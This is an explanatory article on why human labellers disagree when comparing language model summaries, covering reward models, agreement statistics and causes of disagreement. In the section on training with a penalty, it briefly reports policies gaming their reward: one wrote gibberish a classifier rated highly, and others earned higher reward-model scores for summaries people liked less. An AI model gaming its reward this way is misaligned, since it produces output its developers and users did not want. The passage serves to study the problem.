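# Disagreement Between Human Labellers in Preference Data, and How to Choose Labelling Criteria for a Use Case

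## How human comparisons are collected and turned into a reward

Preference data records people's judgements about which of two or more language model outputs is better. A language model first learns to continue text the way its training documents do, one token (a small piece of a word) at a time. This training does not distinguish a good summary of an article from a fluent but useless one. Developers can write a program to check the answer to an arithmetic problem, but nobody knows how to write one that judges a summary, so they show people the outputs, ask which is better, and train the model towards whatever people choose. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

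Labellers, whom papers also call annotators, raters or AI trainers, judge the completions a model writes. A completion is the text a model writes in answer to a prompt. A comparison is one labeller's choice of the best among two or more completions for the same prompt.

Summarisation is a good running example, partly because one early project documented its labelling unusually well. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. Those models are now obsolete, but Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) still present the same stages as the standard pipeline in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians.

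### Collecting the comparisons

For each Reddit post, the researchers collected summaries from several sources, including the model being trained, the version it started from and the post's own author. They sent pairs of these summaries to labellers in large batches. One pair, which the paper prints as a random example, summarises a post by a pet owner who has tried every flea treatment available. Only a drug called Comfortis has worked, and the owner asks whether it harms pets and whether anyone has found something else that lasts. Summary A wrongly lists Comfortis among the products that fleas are becoming resistant to. Summary B says that nothing works, which repeats the post's opening complaint but leaves out the one exception. The labeller has to decide which error is worse.

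Labellers first wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before seeing the post, because ambiguities are often harder to notice once one knows the story. They then compared the two summaries on a 9-point scale, from confidence that A is better to confidence that B is. Their instructions listed six qualities: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Qualities nearer the top of the list carried more weight, though the researchers added that "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions". Labelling criteria are a set of qualities like this, together with any stated order or weights.

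The researchers first had recruits label a shared set of summaries, and for some pairs told them which summary the researchers had picked and why. They kept the recruits who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and continued to drop the weakest labellers during the project. So any agreement rate calculated from this data describes people whom the researchers had selected and coached to agree.

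In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) first asked labellers for a mark out of ten, which would seem to carry more information than a choice. But good labellers used the scale differently, so one person's 6 might be another's 8. If scores bunched on a few values, such as 7 and 8, a careless labeller could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Scores also drifted during training as labellers adjusted to the model's changing output.

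Stiennon and colleagues released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. Most pairs went to a single labeller because the researchers wanted as many labelled pairs as possible, but other labellers also answered about 10–20% of each labeller's questions. Training uses only which completion the labeller preferred, not how strongly they preferred it on the 9-point scale. Nathan Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course that almost everyone does the same, reducing each rating to one chosen and one rejected completion.

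### From choices to scores

Training a model takes far more judgements than people can supply. The final training runs in the Reddit project went through a million summaries, against some 65,000 human comparisons. The researchers therefore built a stand-in for the labellers, a reward model. This is a language model with a new last layer, which outputs a single number where the old one would have predicted the next token. Given a post and a summary, it returns a score. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

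P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two completions, and P is the probability that a labeller picks A. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, P is 50%. If A scores 2 points higher than B, P is 88%, and if it scores 4 points higher, P is 98%. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and a single score can't be interpreted until a zero point is chosen. Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of the human-written summaries to 0.

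Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible. In practice one minimises a quantity called the loss:

loss(θ) = − average over D of log sigmoid(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l))

D is the dataset of comparisons. In each comparison, x is the prompt, y_w is the completion the labeller chose (w for winner) and y_l is the one they rejected (l for loser). The reward model's parameters, θ, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and r_θ(x, y) is the score the model gives completion y for prompt x. The logarithm is natural and is negative for any probability below 1, so the minus sign makes the loss positive. The loss shrinks as the model assigns higher probability to the labellers' recorded choices.

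In an example with invented numbers, the model scores flea summary A at −0.5 and B at 1.5. It therefore assigns a probability of 0.88 to the labeller choosing B and 0.12 to the labeller choosing A. The loss on this pair is about 0.13 if the labeller chose B and about 2.13 if the labeller chose A. Training then adjusts θ to move the gap between the scores in the labeller's direction. The push on the gap is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the labeller's choice, which is 0.12 for B and 0.88 for A, so the choices the model predicted badly move the gap most.

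The same idea extends to more than two options. Ziegler and colleagues showed labellers four completions at a time. The probability of choosing A is then e^r(A) divided by the sum of the same expression over all four completions. With two options, this reduces to the formula above.

The formula has one score per completion. It has no term for who is judging or what they want the text for, so the predicted probability is the same for every labeller. As Liu and colleagues point out, using the formula amounts to assuming that every labeller's choices come from the same underlying preferences. When labellers disagree, as they often do, the fitted scores are some compromise between them. Liu and colleagues review extensions that add a term for the labeller.

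The missing purpose is easier to overlook. The Reddit researchers judged a summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who will read only the summary, but the reward model's input contains just the post and the summary, with no mention of that reader. If a second team had collected comparisons for people deciding whether to open a post, and had added them to D, the loss would have treated both sets as evidence about the same score. A developer can avoid this by including the intended reader in the prompt x.

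Lambert lists what the single reward number has to combine: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, as well as the influence of the labeller's psychology and culture and of the labelling interface. Giving each completion one score also puts all completions in a single ranking. If A beats B more often than not, and B beats C more often than not, the scores imply that A must also beat C more often than not. Lambert notes that people's preferences over complicated things do not always follow this pattern.

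### Training on the score

The language model now in training goes by the name of policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries things and adjusts towards whatever earns reward. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring summaries become likelier. No labeller takes part in this loop. The reward is the score minus a penalty:

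R(x, y) = r_θ(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)]

In this expression, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes y in answer to x, π_start(y|x) is the same probability for the model it started from, and β scales the penalty for moving away from that model. The main runs use a β of 0.05, so a summary that has become a thousand times more likely than it was at the start loses about 0.35 points.

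The penalty keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained. Ziegler and colleagues removed it in a test that used a classifier of product reviews in place of labellers. The policy wrote gibberish ("easily easily easily!"), which the classifier rated 99.97% likely to be positive. Stiennon and colleagues kept the penalty but gradually weakened it. Labellers liked the summaries more at first and then less, until higher reward model scores went with summaries that people liked less.

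At moderate strength, the method produced a policy with 1.3 billion parameters whose summaries labellers preferred to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times the size that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries. The researchers could then sample from the new policy, send new pairs to labellers and repeat the process.

Some later methods drop the separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), fits the policy directly to the comparisons, replacing the score in the Bradley-Terry formula with β times the log ratio from the penalty. The formula still has no term for who is judging.

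### Human preference data in 2025 and 2026

Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. When a program can check the result, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers use that check as the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reward-based training, recommends making tasks checkable whenever possible and using reward models trained on human preferences or labels only for tasks that no program can check. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model, describes using verifiers to score checkable tasks and a reward model trained on pairwise preference data to score the rest.

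AI-written labels have also replaced part of the labellers' work, because they cost much less. Liu and colleagues cite results in which AI labels match human ones on summarisation and dialogue, but add that many systems keep some human supervision as an anchor. They also regard checkable rewards as a complement to human feedback, since such rewards capture little of helpfulness, tone or style. Human comparisons are also used to rank finished models. Lambert mentions Arena, a company that runs public side-by-side votes. In 2026 it reached about $100 million in annualised revenue, some eight months after it began selling such tests to businesses. Outsiders have difficulty learning how much human preference data goes into a given commercial model, and Lambert calls the collection and processing of this data the most opaque part of the whole process.

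### Measuring agreement

The agreement rate is the share of items on which two people make the same choice. On the pairs that Stiennon and colleagues used to evaluate their models, labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time. That sounds respectable until one asks what guessing would yield. Two people who toss coins agree half the time, since a quarter of the time both land on A and a quarter of the time both land on B. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

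kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is how far the two people's agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most it could exceed chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance. For the Reddit labellers, kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.46.

Cohen's method computes chance agreement from how often each labeller gives each answer, so it isn't always 50%. If the newer model's summary always came first and both labellers chose it 80% of the time, chance agreement would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, and the same 73% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.16. When the order is shuffled, labellers who judge the text and ignore its position should choose the first summary about half the time, so 50% is the right figure.

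Raw agreement rates from two-way and four-way choices are not directly comparable, because two people guessing at random agree 50% of the time with two options but only 25% with four. In the study by Ziegler and colleagues, pairs of authors agreed on 61% (±5 points) of four-way choices between Reddit summaries. This gives a kappa of (0.61 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.48, slightly above the other study's 0.46, even though the other study's raw rate was higher, at 73%. Hired labellers in the Ziegler study agreed on only 46% of choices (a kappa of 0.28) according to the paper's appendix, though the main text gives 46% as the agreement between an author and a labeller. Kappa corrects only for the difference in chance agreement. Picking the best of four may still be the harder task, since the top two of four drafts are usually closer in quality than two drafts drawn at random.

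Two labellers would have a kappa of 0.46 if they always agreed on 46% of the pairs and each chose at random on the other 54%. They would also have a kappa of 0.46 if every pair split the pool of labellers 84 to 16. Telling these cases apart requires several labellers to judge the same pair, and the Reddit project collected one label for most pairs.

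## Why careful readers prefer different summaries of the same text

A 20-year-old man posts on Reddit's dating advice forum because he has his first ever date tomorrow. He had a girlfriend for three years, but they never went on dates. He met the new girl at a festival a few days ago, where they talked, held hands and danced. They will cycle half an hour to the beach, but the weather won't be good enough for swimming. He is nervous and excited, and wants to know what to bring and what to do.

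Stiennon and colleagues print this post with three summaries. The poster wrote one, a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries wrote another, and a model trained on human feedback wrote the third.

| Detail in the post | Poster's own summary | Imitation-trained model | Feedback-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date at the beach | yes | yes | yes |
| Asks what to bring and do | yes | yes | yes |
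| It is a first date | yes | no | yes |
| He is nervous | yes | no | yes |
| Three-year relationship | yes | no | no |
| They met a few days ago | no | yes | no |
| The date is tomorrow | no | no | yes |
| They are going by bicycle | no | no | yes |
| No swimming | no | no | no |
| Length in words | 21 | 25 | 28 |

The poster's own summary is the shortest and the only one to mention his earlier relationship. This matters because a man who has been in a three-year relationship needs different advice from a complete beginner. But the wording could describe someone dating again after a break-up, and "terrified" is stronger than anything in the post. Only the imitation-trained model's summary explains that the two have just met, which affects what a reader would suggest they do all afternoon. It is also the plainest of the three, but it gives no sign that he is nervous. The feedback-trained model's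 summary has the most detail, including the bicycles, which limit what he can carry, but it includes an unnecessary "Thanks!" and doesn't mention the girl. All three omit the weather, so a reader might suggest an unsuitable activity, such as swimming.

A reader could defend any of these as the best without having misread anything.

### Why the post can't settle the choice

The general argument behind the example has four steps:

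1. A summary can be good or bad in several respects.
2. A short text can't be as good as possible in all of them at once.
3. Nothing in the source text determines how much of one quality is worth giving up for another.
4. So two competent, honest readers can rank the same pair of summaries in opposite orders.

Few would dispute that a summary can be judged on several qualities. When Stiennon and colleagues wanted more detail than a choice between two summaries gives, they asked labellers for separate marks out of seven for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Other researchers use other lists. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) cites a survey that found over 200 variations in terminology across labelling guidelines. Summaries also have a length limit, which was 48 tokens in the Reddit project, so making room for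 one detail means dropping another.

The third step needs defending because the post does settle some things. A summary that says the couple are going to the cinema is wrong, and one that leaves out the request for tips misses the reason he wrote. But nothing in the post determines whether the bicycles matter more than the girlfriend, or whether either is worth six more words. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this when they call the tradeoff between length and coverage an "arbitrary decision". Knowing what the summary is for can help a reader decide how much each detail matters, but that knowledge comes from outside the text.

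Some invented scores make the fourth step concrete. Suppose two readers agree that summary A deserves 6 for coverage and 4 for concision, and that summary B deserves 4 for coverage and 7 for concision. Each reader gives coverage a weight w between 0 and 1 and concision the rest, 1 − w. The totals are:

A = 6w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 2w

B = 4w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 3w

The two scores are equal when 4 + 2w = 7 − 3w, which gives w = 0.6. A reader with a weight of 0.8 picks A, scoring it 5.6 against 4.6 for B. A reader with a weight of 0.4 picks B, scoring it 5.8 against 4.8 for A. They choose differently even though they agree about every property of both summaries. If a pool of such readers had weights spread evenly between 0 and 1, 40% would choose A and 60% would choose B. Two readers drawn at random would agree 52% of the time (0.4² + 0.6²), slightly above the 50% expected from coin tosses, even though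 no reader in the pool has made a mistake.

The order can only flip like this when each summary scores higher on a different criterion. If A scored 7 for concision as well as 6 for coverage, every reader who cared at all about coverage would choose it. Readers can also differ over the scores themselves. Someone who thinks A leaves out an important point might give it 5 for coverage, which moves the tipping point from 0.6 to 0.75. A reader whose weight for coverage stays at 0.7 would then switch from A to B.

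Stiennon and colleagues give a real example of such a split. In the post being summarised, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 is about to shop for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. She is afraid she will burst into tears and cause offence, and she is also having trouble organising her bridal party. Summary A mentions the bridal party but says she has doubts about trying on dresses, which isn't quite what she wrote. Summary B is accurate but misses most of the post, covering only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law. Four labellers chose A and three chose B, so only 9 of the 21 possible pairs of labellers (43%) agreed. The researchers chose this example from ten with similarly divided votes because it showed a trade-off between accuracy and coverage. It therefore isn't typical, but it shows that the trade-off occurs in real data, among labellers whom the researchers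 had trained to agree.

### How often the researchers agreed with each other

On one set of comparisons, between summaries from the smaller imitation-trained model, the researchers who wrote the instructions agreed with each other about as often as labellers agreed with them. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points) and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points), a difference within the margin of error. If labellers disagreed mainly because some of them had misunderstood the task, researchers should have agreed with each other much more often than labellers agreed with them.

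Agreement depended heavily on which summaries were compared. Researchers agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons, between a summary sampled quite randomly from an imitation-trained model and the human-written one. They agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest, between two summaries sampled quite randomly from a single model trained on human feedback. If chance agreement is 50%, these rates correspond to kappas of 0.60 and 0.30. Labellers' agreement also varied, from 71% (±3 points) when both summaries came from the larger imitation-trained model to 60% (±6 points) when both came from the feedback-trained model of the same size.

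Differences in how readers weight a summary's qualities would produce more disagreement when two summaries are close, because the weights then decide which one scores higher. When one summary is much better, nearly any weights favour it. Carelessness would produce the same pattern, because inattention is also more likely to change the choice between two close summaries. Taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This gain doesn't show whether the disagreement came from carelessness or from differences in taste, because a majority vote can cancel careless mistakes and also outvote unusual tastes.

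Length gives more direct evidence of a trade-off. The feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries than people did, because labellers tended to prefer longer ones within the limit. To measure the effect of length, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted each choice from the policies that had written the summaries and the ratio of the summaries' lengths. They then used it to estimate what labellers would have chosen if the lengths had been equal. The preference for the trained models over the human-written summaries fell by about 5 points, though labellers would still have preferred the larger model's summaries about 65% of the time. At that model size, length accounted for about a third of the advantage that training on human feedback had over imitation alone.

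So most of the improvement remains, but part of it depends on the labellers' preference for fuller summaries. Someone who wanted the shortest usable version would have less reason to prefer the trained model. The reward model was more biased towards longer summaries than the labellers were. When a person improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

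### Whether discussion improves the judgements

The researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other. This may weaken the argument so far, because it could mean that each comparison had one right answer, which people missed before discussing it.

Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, urge caution about this figure. Citing the psychologist Muzafer Sherif's 1936 work, they argue that a judgement a group reaches by discussion isn't necessarily better than its members' initial judgements, because people want to conform. In Sherif's best-known experiment, people in a dark room estimated how far a point of light had moved. When they gave their estimates aloud in a group, the estimates converged, although the light hadn't moved.

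Discussion might raise agreement because one labeller points out an error the other missed, because the two settle on a common weighting, or because one gives way. Only the first corrects a mistake. In the wedding-dress case, a colleague could point out to a labeller that summary A misreports the woman's doubts, but a labeller who had already noticed this and still thought A the better account of her situation would have nothing to correct. The 95% figure doesn't distinguish between these two labellers.

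Two other projects measured agreement before and after raters compared their judgements. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had three people who had written papers on summarisation rate 16 models' summaries of 100 news articles. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two raters and treats small disagreements as less serious than large ones. Alpha was 0.41 in the first round. The experts then reviewed the cases in which their scores were far apart, this time seeing each other's scores, and alpha rose to 0.71. Fabbri and colleagues warned that this could pull scores towards the first-round average, and encouraged the experts to stay critical. Relevance and coherence remained the most disputed qualities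 after the second round.

In the second project, *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), three experienced raters scored summaries of opinions about products. Their average agreement rose from 0.70 to 0.86 after discussion. But the raters had to keep discussing any scores that differed by two points or more until the gap was at most one point, so agreement would have risen even if nobody's judgement had improved.

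A better test would have the same people judge new pairs separately after their discussion. If they agreed more than before, they would at least have learned a common standard. Testing whether they had also become more accurate would require cases with a known answer, such as summaries with planted errors. *LongEval* (2023) compared how well two groups spotted planted errors, though without any discussion. Crowd workers, whom researchers hire online for small tasks, were right 62% of the time, with a kappa of 0.15. Freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. So some disagreement between labellers is plainly error, and better-qualified people make fewer errors. The group that agreed more was also more accurate, but on a question that had a correct answer. The choice between two accurate summaries of the beach post has no correct answer,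 so agreement after discussion wouldn't make either choice correct.

### What people pick out of the same text

Well before anyone trained language models on comparisons, summarisation researchers found that people summarising the same documents included different things. This was a problem because the researchers wanted a model answer to score other summaries against, whether automatically or by hand. Nenkova and Passonneau, in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, built their method on the idea that no single best summary exists.

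In *Evaluating Content Selection in Human- or Machine-Generated Summaries*, Passonneau and Nenkova (2003) present their pyramid method, which starts with several people's summaries of the same material. An analyst breaks these into content units, each a single piece of information, and weights each unit by the number of people who included it. The resulting inventory can be used to score a new summary of any length. It is called a pyramid because it usually has a few units at the top that almost everyone included and many at the bottom that only one person did.

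The beach post can illustrate the counting, although two of its three summaries come from models and the method uses human ones. All three summaries mention the date at the beach and the request for advice on what to bring and do, so these units get a weight of 3 each. The first date and his nerves each appear in two summaries and get a weight of 2. The other details each appear in one and get a weight of 1. A new summary with room for only three units should include both units with a weight of 3, plus either the first date or the nerves. Both versions score 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. In *The Pyramid Method*, Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown set out to capture the fact that summaries with different content can be equally good and informative.

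Variation between writers is good evidence for the third step of the argument, since writers given the same source filled the limited space differently. It is weaker evidence about labellers' choices, because someone who would have mentioned the nerves might still be happy with a summary that mentions the first date.

Stiennon and colleagues found a case where the reader's situation did change the verdict. Their labellers rated the first three sentences of news articles higher, as summaries, than the highlights the publisher had written. The three sentences were 50% longer, but the labellers still preferred them after a correction for length. The researchers then examined the 20 cases, out of 143, in which a labeller had preferred the three sentences by at least 3 points on a 7-point scale. In 13 of them, the highlights left out a key point of the article. The publisher had often written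 the highlights for readers who had already seen the headline, which the labellers hadn't. (In 10 of the 20, the highlights also contained information that wasn't in the article.) The same highlights could therefore be adequate for a visitor to the news site and poor for a labeller.

Labellers' preferences may depend on their backgrounds as well as on what they have just read. Hagendorff and Fabi cite studies from the 1980s on how a reader's background affects what seems relevant. Of the 21 Reddit labellers who answered a voluntary survey, 43% were in their twenties and none was over 60. Hagendorff and Fabi infer that the summaries would underrepresent what interests older people, which is plausible, but they don't test it.

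### Which qualities people agree on

If much honest disagreement comes from judgements of importance, people should agree more about whether a summary is accurate than about whether it includes the right things. The expert ratings from *SummEval* fit this prediction. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that the experts' agreement (alpha) was 0.80 for factual consistency, 0.59 for fluency and 0.40 for relevance, which *SummEval* defines as the selection of important content.

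Fabbri and colleagues also had five crowd workers rate every summary. The crowd's average scores had almost no correlation with the experts'. Much of this gap probably came from misunderstanding the criteria rather than from differences of opinion. For example, one summary repeats the word "camera" three times in a row but contains no factual errors. The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency. The crowd gave it 2.8 and 3.2, so they had partly treated a writing fault as a factual one. The crowd workers also tended to give a summary similar scores for all four qualities. Yet their alpha was 0.49, higher than the experts' 0.41 in the first round, so labellers can agree fairly well with each other without clearly separating the qualities they are rating.

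Labellers agree more when someone else has already decided what matters. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), crowd workers checked whether a summary contained particular single facts, and reached an alpha of about 0.75. In *MAPLE* (2026), labellers looked for the sentences in clinical trial reports that dealt with 16 named aspects, such as funding, and then summarised them. Kappa for choosing the sentences averaged 0.80, which is somewhat inflated because the calculation counted it as perfect agreement when both labellers found nothing to select. Kappa was at least 0.93 for funding, registration and blinding (whether participants knew which treatment they were getting), which trial reports tend to state in standard wording. It fell to 0.44 for the comparator, the treatment against which researchers test the new one. Some trials combine treatments, and their reports don't clearly separate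 the new treatment from the comparator, so labellers can disagree even on a fixed question when the source is ambiguous. But the 16 aspects were chosen before the labellers began, so they didn't have to decide what was worth including, which is what the readers of the beach post disagree about.

A tight length limit evidently doesn't guarantee disagreement. *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured agreement by comparing the spread of people's ratings with the widest spread possible. For summaries, agreement was lowest on clarity, at 0.68. For headlines, it was about 0.88 or higher, even though a headline has to leave out more than a summary does. People may share firm expectations of what a headline should keep and leave out, but the ratings alone can't confirm that.

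*LOOMSUM* (2026) reports how often three people agreed when rating summaries of long documents that mix text and tables, before they had discussed their ratings. Depending on the quality being rated, all three gave identical scores in 69% to 75% of cases, and their scores were within one point of each other in 75% to 81%. Most disagreements therefore involved a gap of two or more points. Slight differences in how strictly people mark would mostly produce one-point gaps, so these wider gaps suggest that someone had missed something or was judging by a different standard.

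Experienced labellers also prefer different summaries. Gooding and colleagues studied six trained labellers at Google, each with at least six months of practice, who chose the best of five summaries. Their average kappa was 0.59. One labeller agreed poorly with two colleagues (0.34 and 0.36) but reached 0.59 with another. Carelessness alone would have lowered that labeller's agreement with everyone, so it seems at least as likely that they applied a different standard. Agreement also depended on how the task was presented. Average kappa fell to 0.46 when the labellers used a new interface that also asked them to rank as many of the top summaries as they liked. It recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 judgements as they got used to the interface, so some of the drop didn't come from differences in what they valued in a summary.

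Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026), in *Information Satisfaction*, decided against using agreement as a measure of quality because people with different backgrounds should be expected to disagree about the same summary. They recruited 20 volunteers, including researchers, nurses and students, who asked questions from their own work and compared summaries of the research papers a search returned. Some summaries came from a model that was given the volunteer's field, expertise and purpose, and others from the same model without that information. In the final round of comparisons, volunteers chose the tailored summary in 79 of the 125 cases where they had a preference (63%). After adjusting for which model wrote each summary, the researchers estimated that tailoring multiplied the odds of winning by 1.86 for the stronger model, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.01, which is almost no effect,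 to 3.42. Volunteers never saw summaries tailored to somebody else, so the extra information may have made the model write better summaries for anyone. Showing a nurse's summary to a materials scientist, and the reverse, would test more directly whether they want different things.

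## What a disagreement between labellers can mean

The four-to-three vote on the wedding-dress summaries doesn't show why people chose as they did. One person who chose summary A may have overlooked that it misreports the woman's doubts. Another may like summaries that cover everything, and a third may have had no view and clicked to get to the next pair. These three votes are identical in the dataset, but a developer would want to correct the first, keep the second and discard the third.

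*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys research on disagreement between labellers and traces it to the data, the task or the labeller. These three categories suit people who build statistical models of labellers, but someone deciding what to do about a disputed comparison needs finer ones. Six cases are worth separating.

### Six reasons for a split vote

A disagreement can mean that a labeller made a slip or missed an error. Someone who skimmed the flea post, for example, could prefer summary A without noticing its mistake about Comfortis. A slip shows when the labeller looks again at the same task and withdraws the choice. Labellers working on *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, rechecked their own labels, corrected the errors they found and sorted the remaining disagreements by cause. They could see each other's choices, so some may have changed a label to match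 a colleague's rather than because they had spotted a mistake. Having each person recheck alone first would avoid this. One of their categories was for disagreements that followed from an earlier one, so a single misreading can produce several disagreements in the data.

Labellers can also disagree because a prompt is ambiguous. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a model to pretend to be a server running PostgreSQL, a database program. In one completion, the model introduces itself as the server and describes its strengths. In the other, it acts as a terminal and waits for a command. Both are reasonable readings of the request. If labellers agree once they learn the missing detail, such as that the user wants to practise typing database commands, the ambiguity probably caused their disagreement. A request to summarise a discussion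 thread is also ambiguous if it doesn't specify whether to include the replies.

Labellers who understand a request the same way may still have different tastes. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer is 356 words long and the other is 53. Taste produces a pattern of choices, so a labeller who prefers the short answer will probably prefer it again next week, and prefer short answers to other questions too.

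Labellers can also disagree because their values differ, and the labels alone may not distinguish this from a difference in taste. For example, a user might ask for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and labellers might have to choose between a completion that says there are none and one that lists some. Asking labellers whether they would mind somebody else receiving the completion they rejected can help separate values from taste. Someone who likes short answers doesn't mind other people reading long ones, but someone who thinks it is wrong to hit a dog doesn't want anyone to get the list.

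Labellers can also read the same criterion differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that "helpful" may mean informative to one labeller, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. If a user has just failed an exam, one labeller might pick the answer that explains the rules for retaking it and another the answer that offers reassurance, even if both would personally want the rules. Criteria that sound more technical have the same problem. In natural language inference, where labellers decide whether one sentence follows from another, *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) describes some who accept a conclusion that adds a small, plausible detail and others who apply a stricter standard and reject it. These two groups would probably also disagree about whether a summary of a post is accurate if it mentions something the post only implies.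 In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), labellers differ in which neighbouring emotions they merge. Labellers are likely to be reading a criterion differently if they define it differently when asked, and agree more once a narrower criterion replaces it.

A labeller may also have no settled preference. In the data that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, one person scored the same exchange three times. The user had typed "Hello" and the model had replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The scores were 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. A labeller with no settled preference gives different answers when shown the same item again, and these differences are not errors that the labeller could correct.

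### What labellers disagreed about in two large datasets

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets whose makers had collected several labels for each pair of completions but published only combined ones. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs. Four labellers judged each pair, chose a completion or declared a tie, and marked each preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five labellers scored each completion from 1 to 5 for overall helpfulness. The researchers treated a gap of 1 between a labeller's two scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

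A pair counted as having diverging preferences if labellers favoured opposite completions and at least one did so more than slightly. HelpSteer2 had a smaller share of these pairs than MultiPref (24% against 39%), but a larger share of all its pairs had labellers who significantly preferred opposite completions (15% against 11%). The original HelpSteer2 release of 10,000 pairs left out those with high disagreement, so anyone who used that version saw less disagreement than the labellers had expressed.

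Weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. If one labeller finds A significantly better and another finds B significantly better, they are four steps apart on a five-point scale, and their disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-step difference.

To find the causes, the researchers drew up a list from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. They arrived at ten:

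| Cause | What the labellers split over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Different valid readings of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether a request is too harmful to answer | 16% | 0% |
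| Capabilities | Whether the model should attempt the task | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | An answer against a refusal | 5% | 4% |
| Two refusals | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False, garbled or mistaken completions | 14% | 24% |

The percentages add up to about 160% for each dataset because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. Verbosity is the most common cause in both, which fits the conflict between length and coverage in summaries. Labellers prefer longer completions on average, but many evidently don't.

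How often each kind of disagreement occurs also depends on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from a dataset that Anthropic built to study harmlessness, which probably explains why MultiPref's labellers often disagreed about safety and refusals while HelpSteer2's rarely did. A dataset of Reddit summaries would presumably have few disagreements about refusals and many about what a summary should include.

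Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than labelling errors. They also show that standard reward models score the disputed pairs about as decisively as the agreed ones. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which defends keeping disagreement, cites their work as showing that pure labelling error accounts for fewer than 25% of the disputes. But the table's row for errors counts pairs in which a completion contains a false claim, a mistake or garbled text, which is different from counting labelling errors. Labellers can split over such a pair because one of them missed the problem, or because both saw it and one minded less. And if a labeller clicks the wrong button on a pair whose main difference is length, the dispute will look like one about verbosity. The true share of labelling errors could therefore be higher or lower than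 the 14% and 24% in the table.

The ten causes describe differences between completions, and the researchers inferred from those differences what the labellers had been thinking. When two labellers disagree over the 356-word and 53-word answers about necklaces, they may have different tastes, they may understand "helpful" differently, or one of them may have no preference. The list has no category for the last two possibilities.

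The researchers also disagreed about some of the causes when three of them independently assigned causes to 50 further pairs from each dataset. Their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated to give partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. This level of agreement is reasonable for such a task, but another team could have produced noticeably different percentages. The samples are also small, so even if the table is based on all 100 pairs from each dataset, the gap between 14% and 24% for errors could be due to chance.

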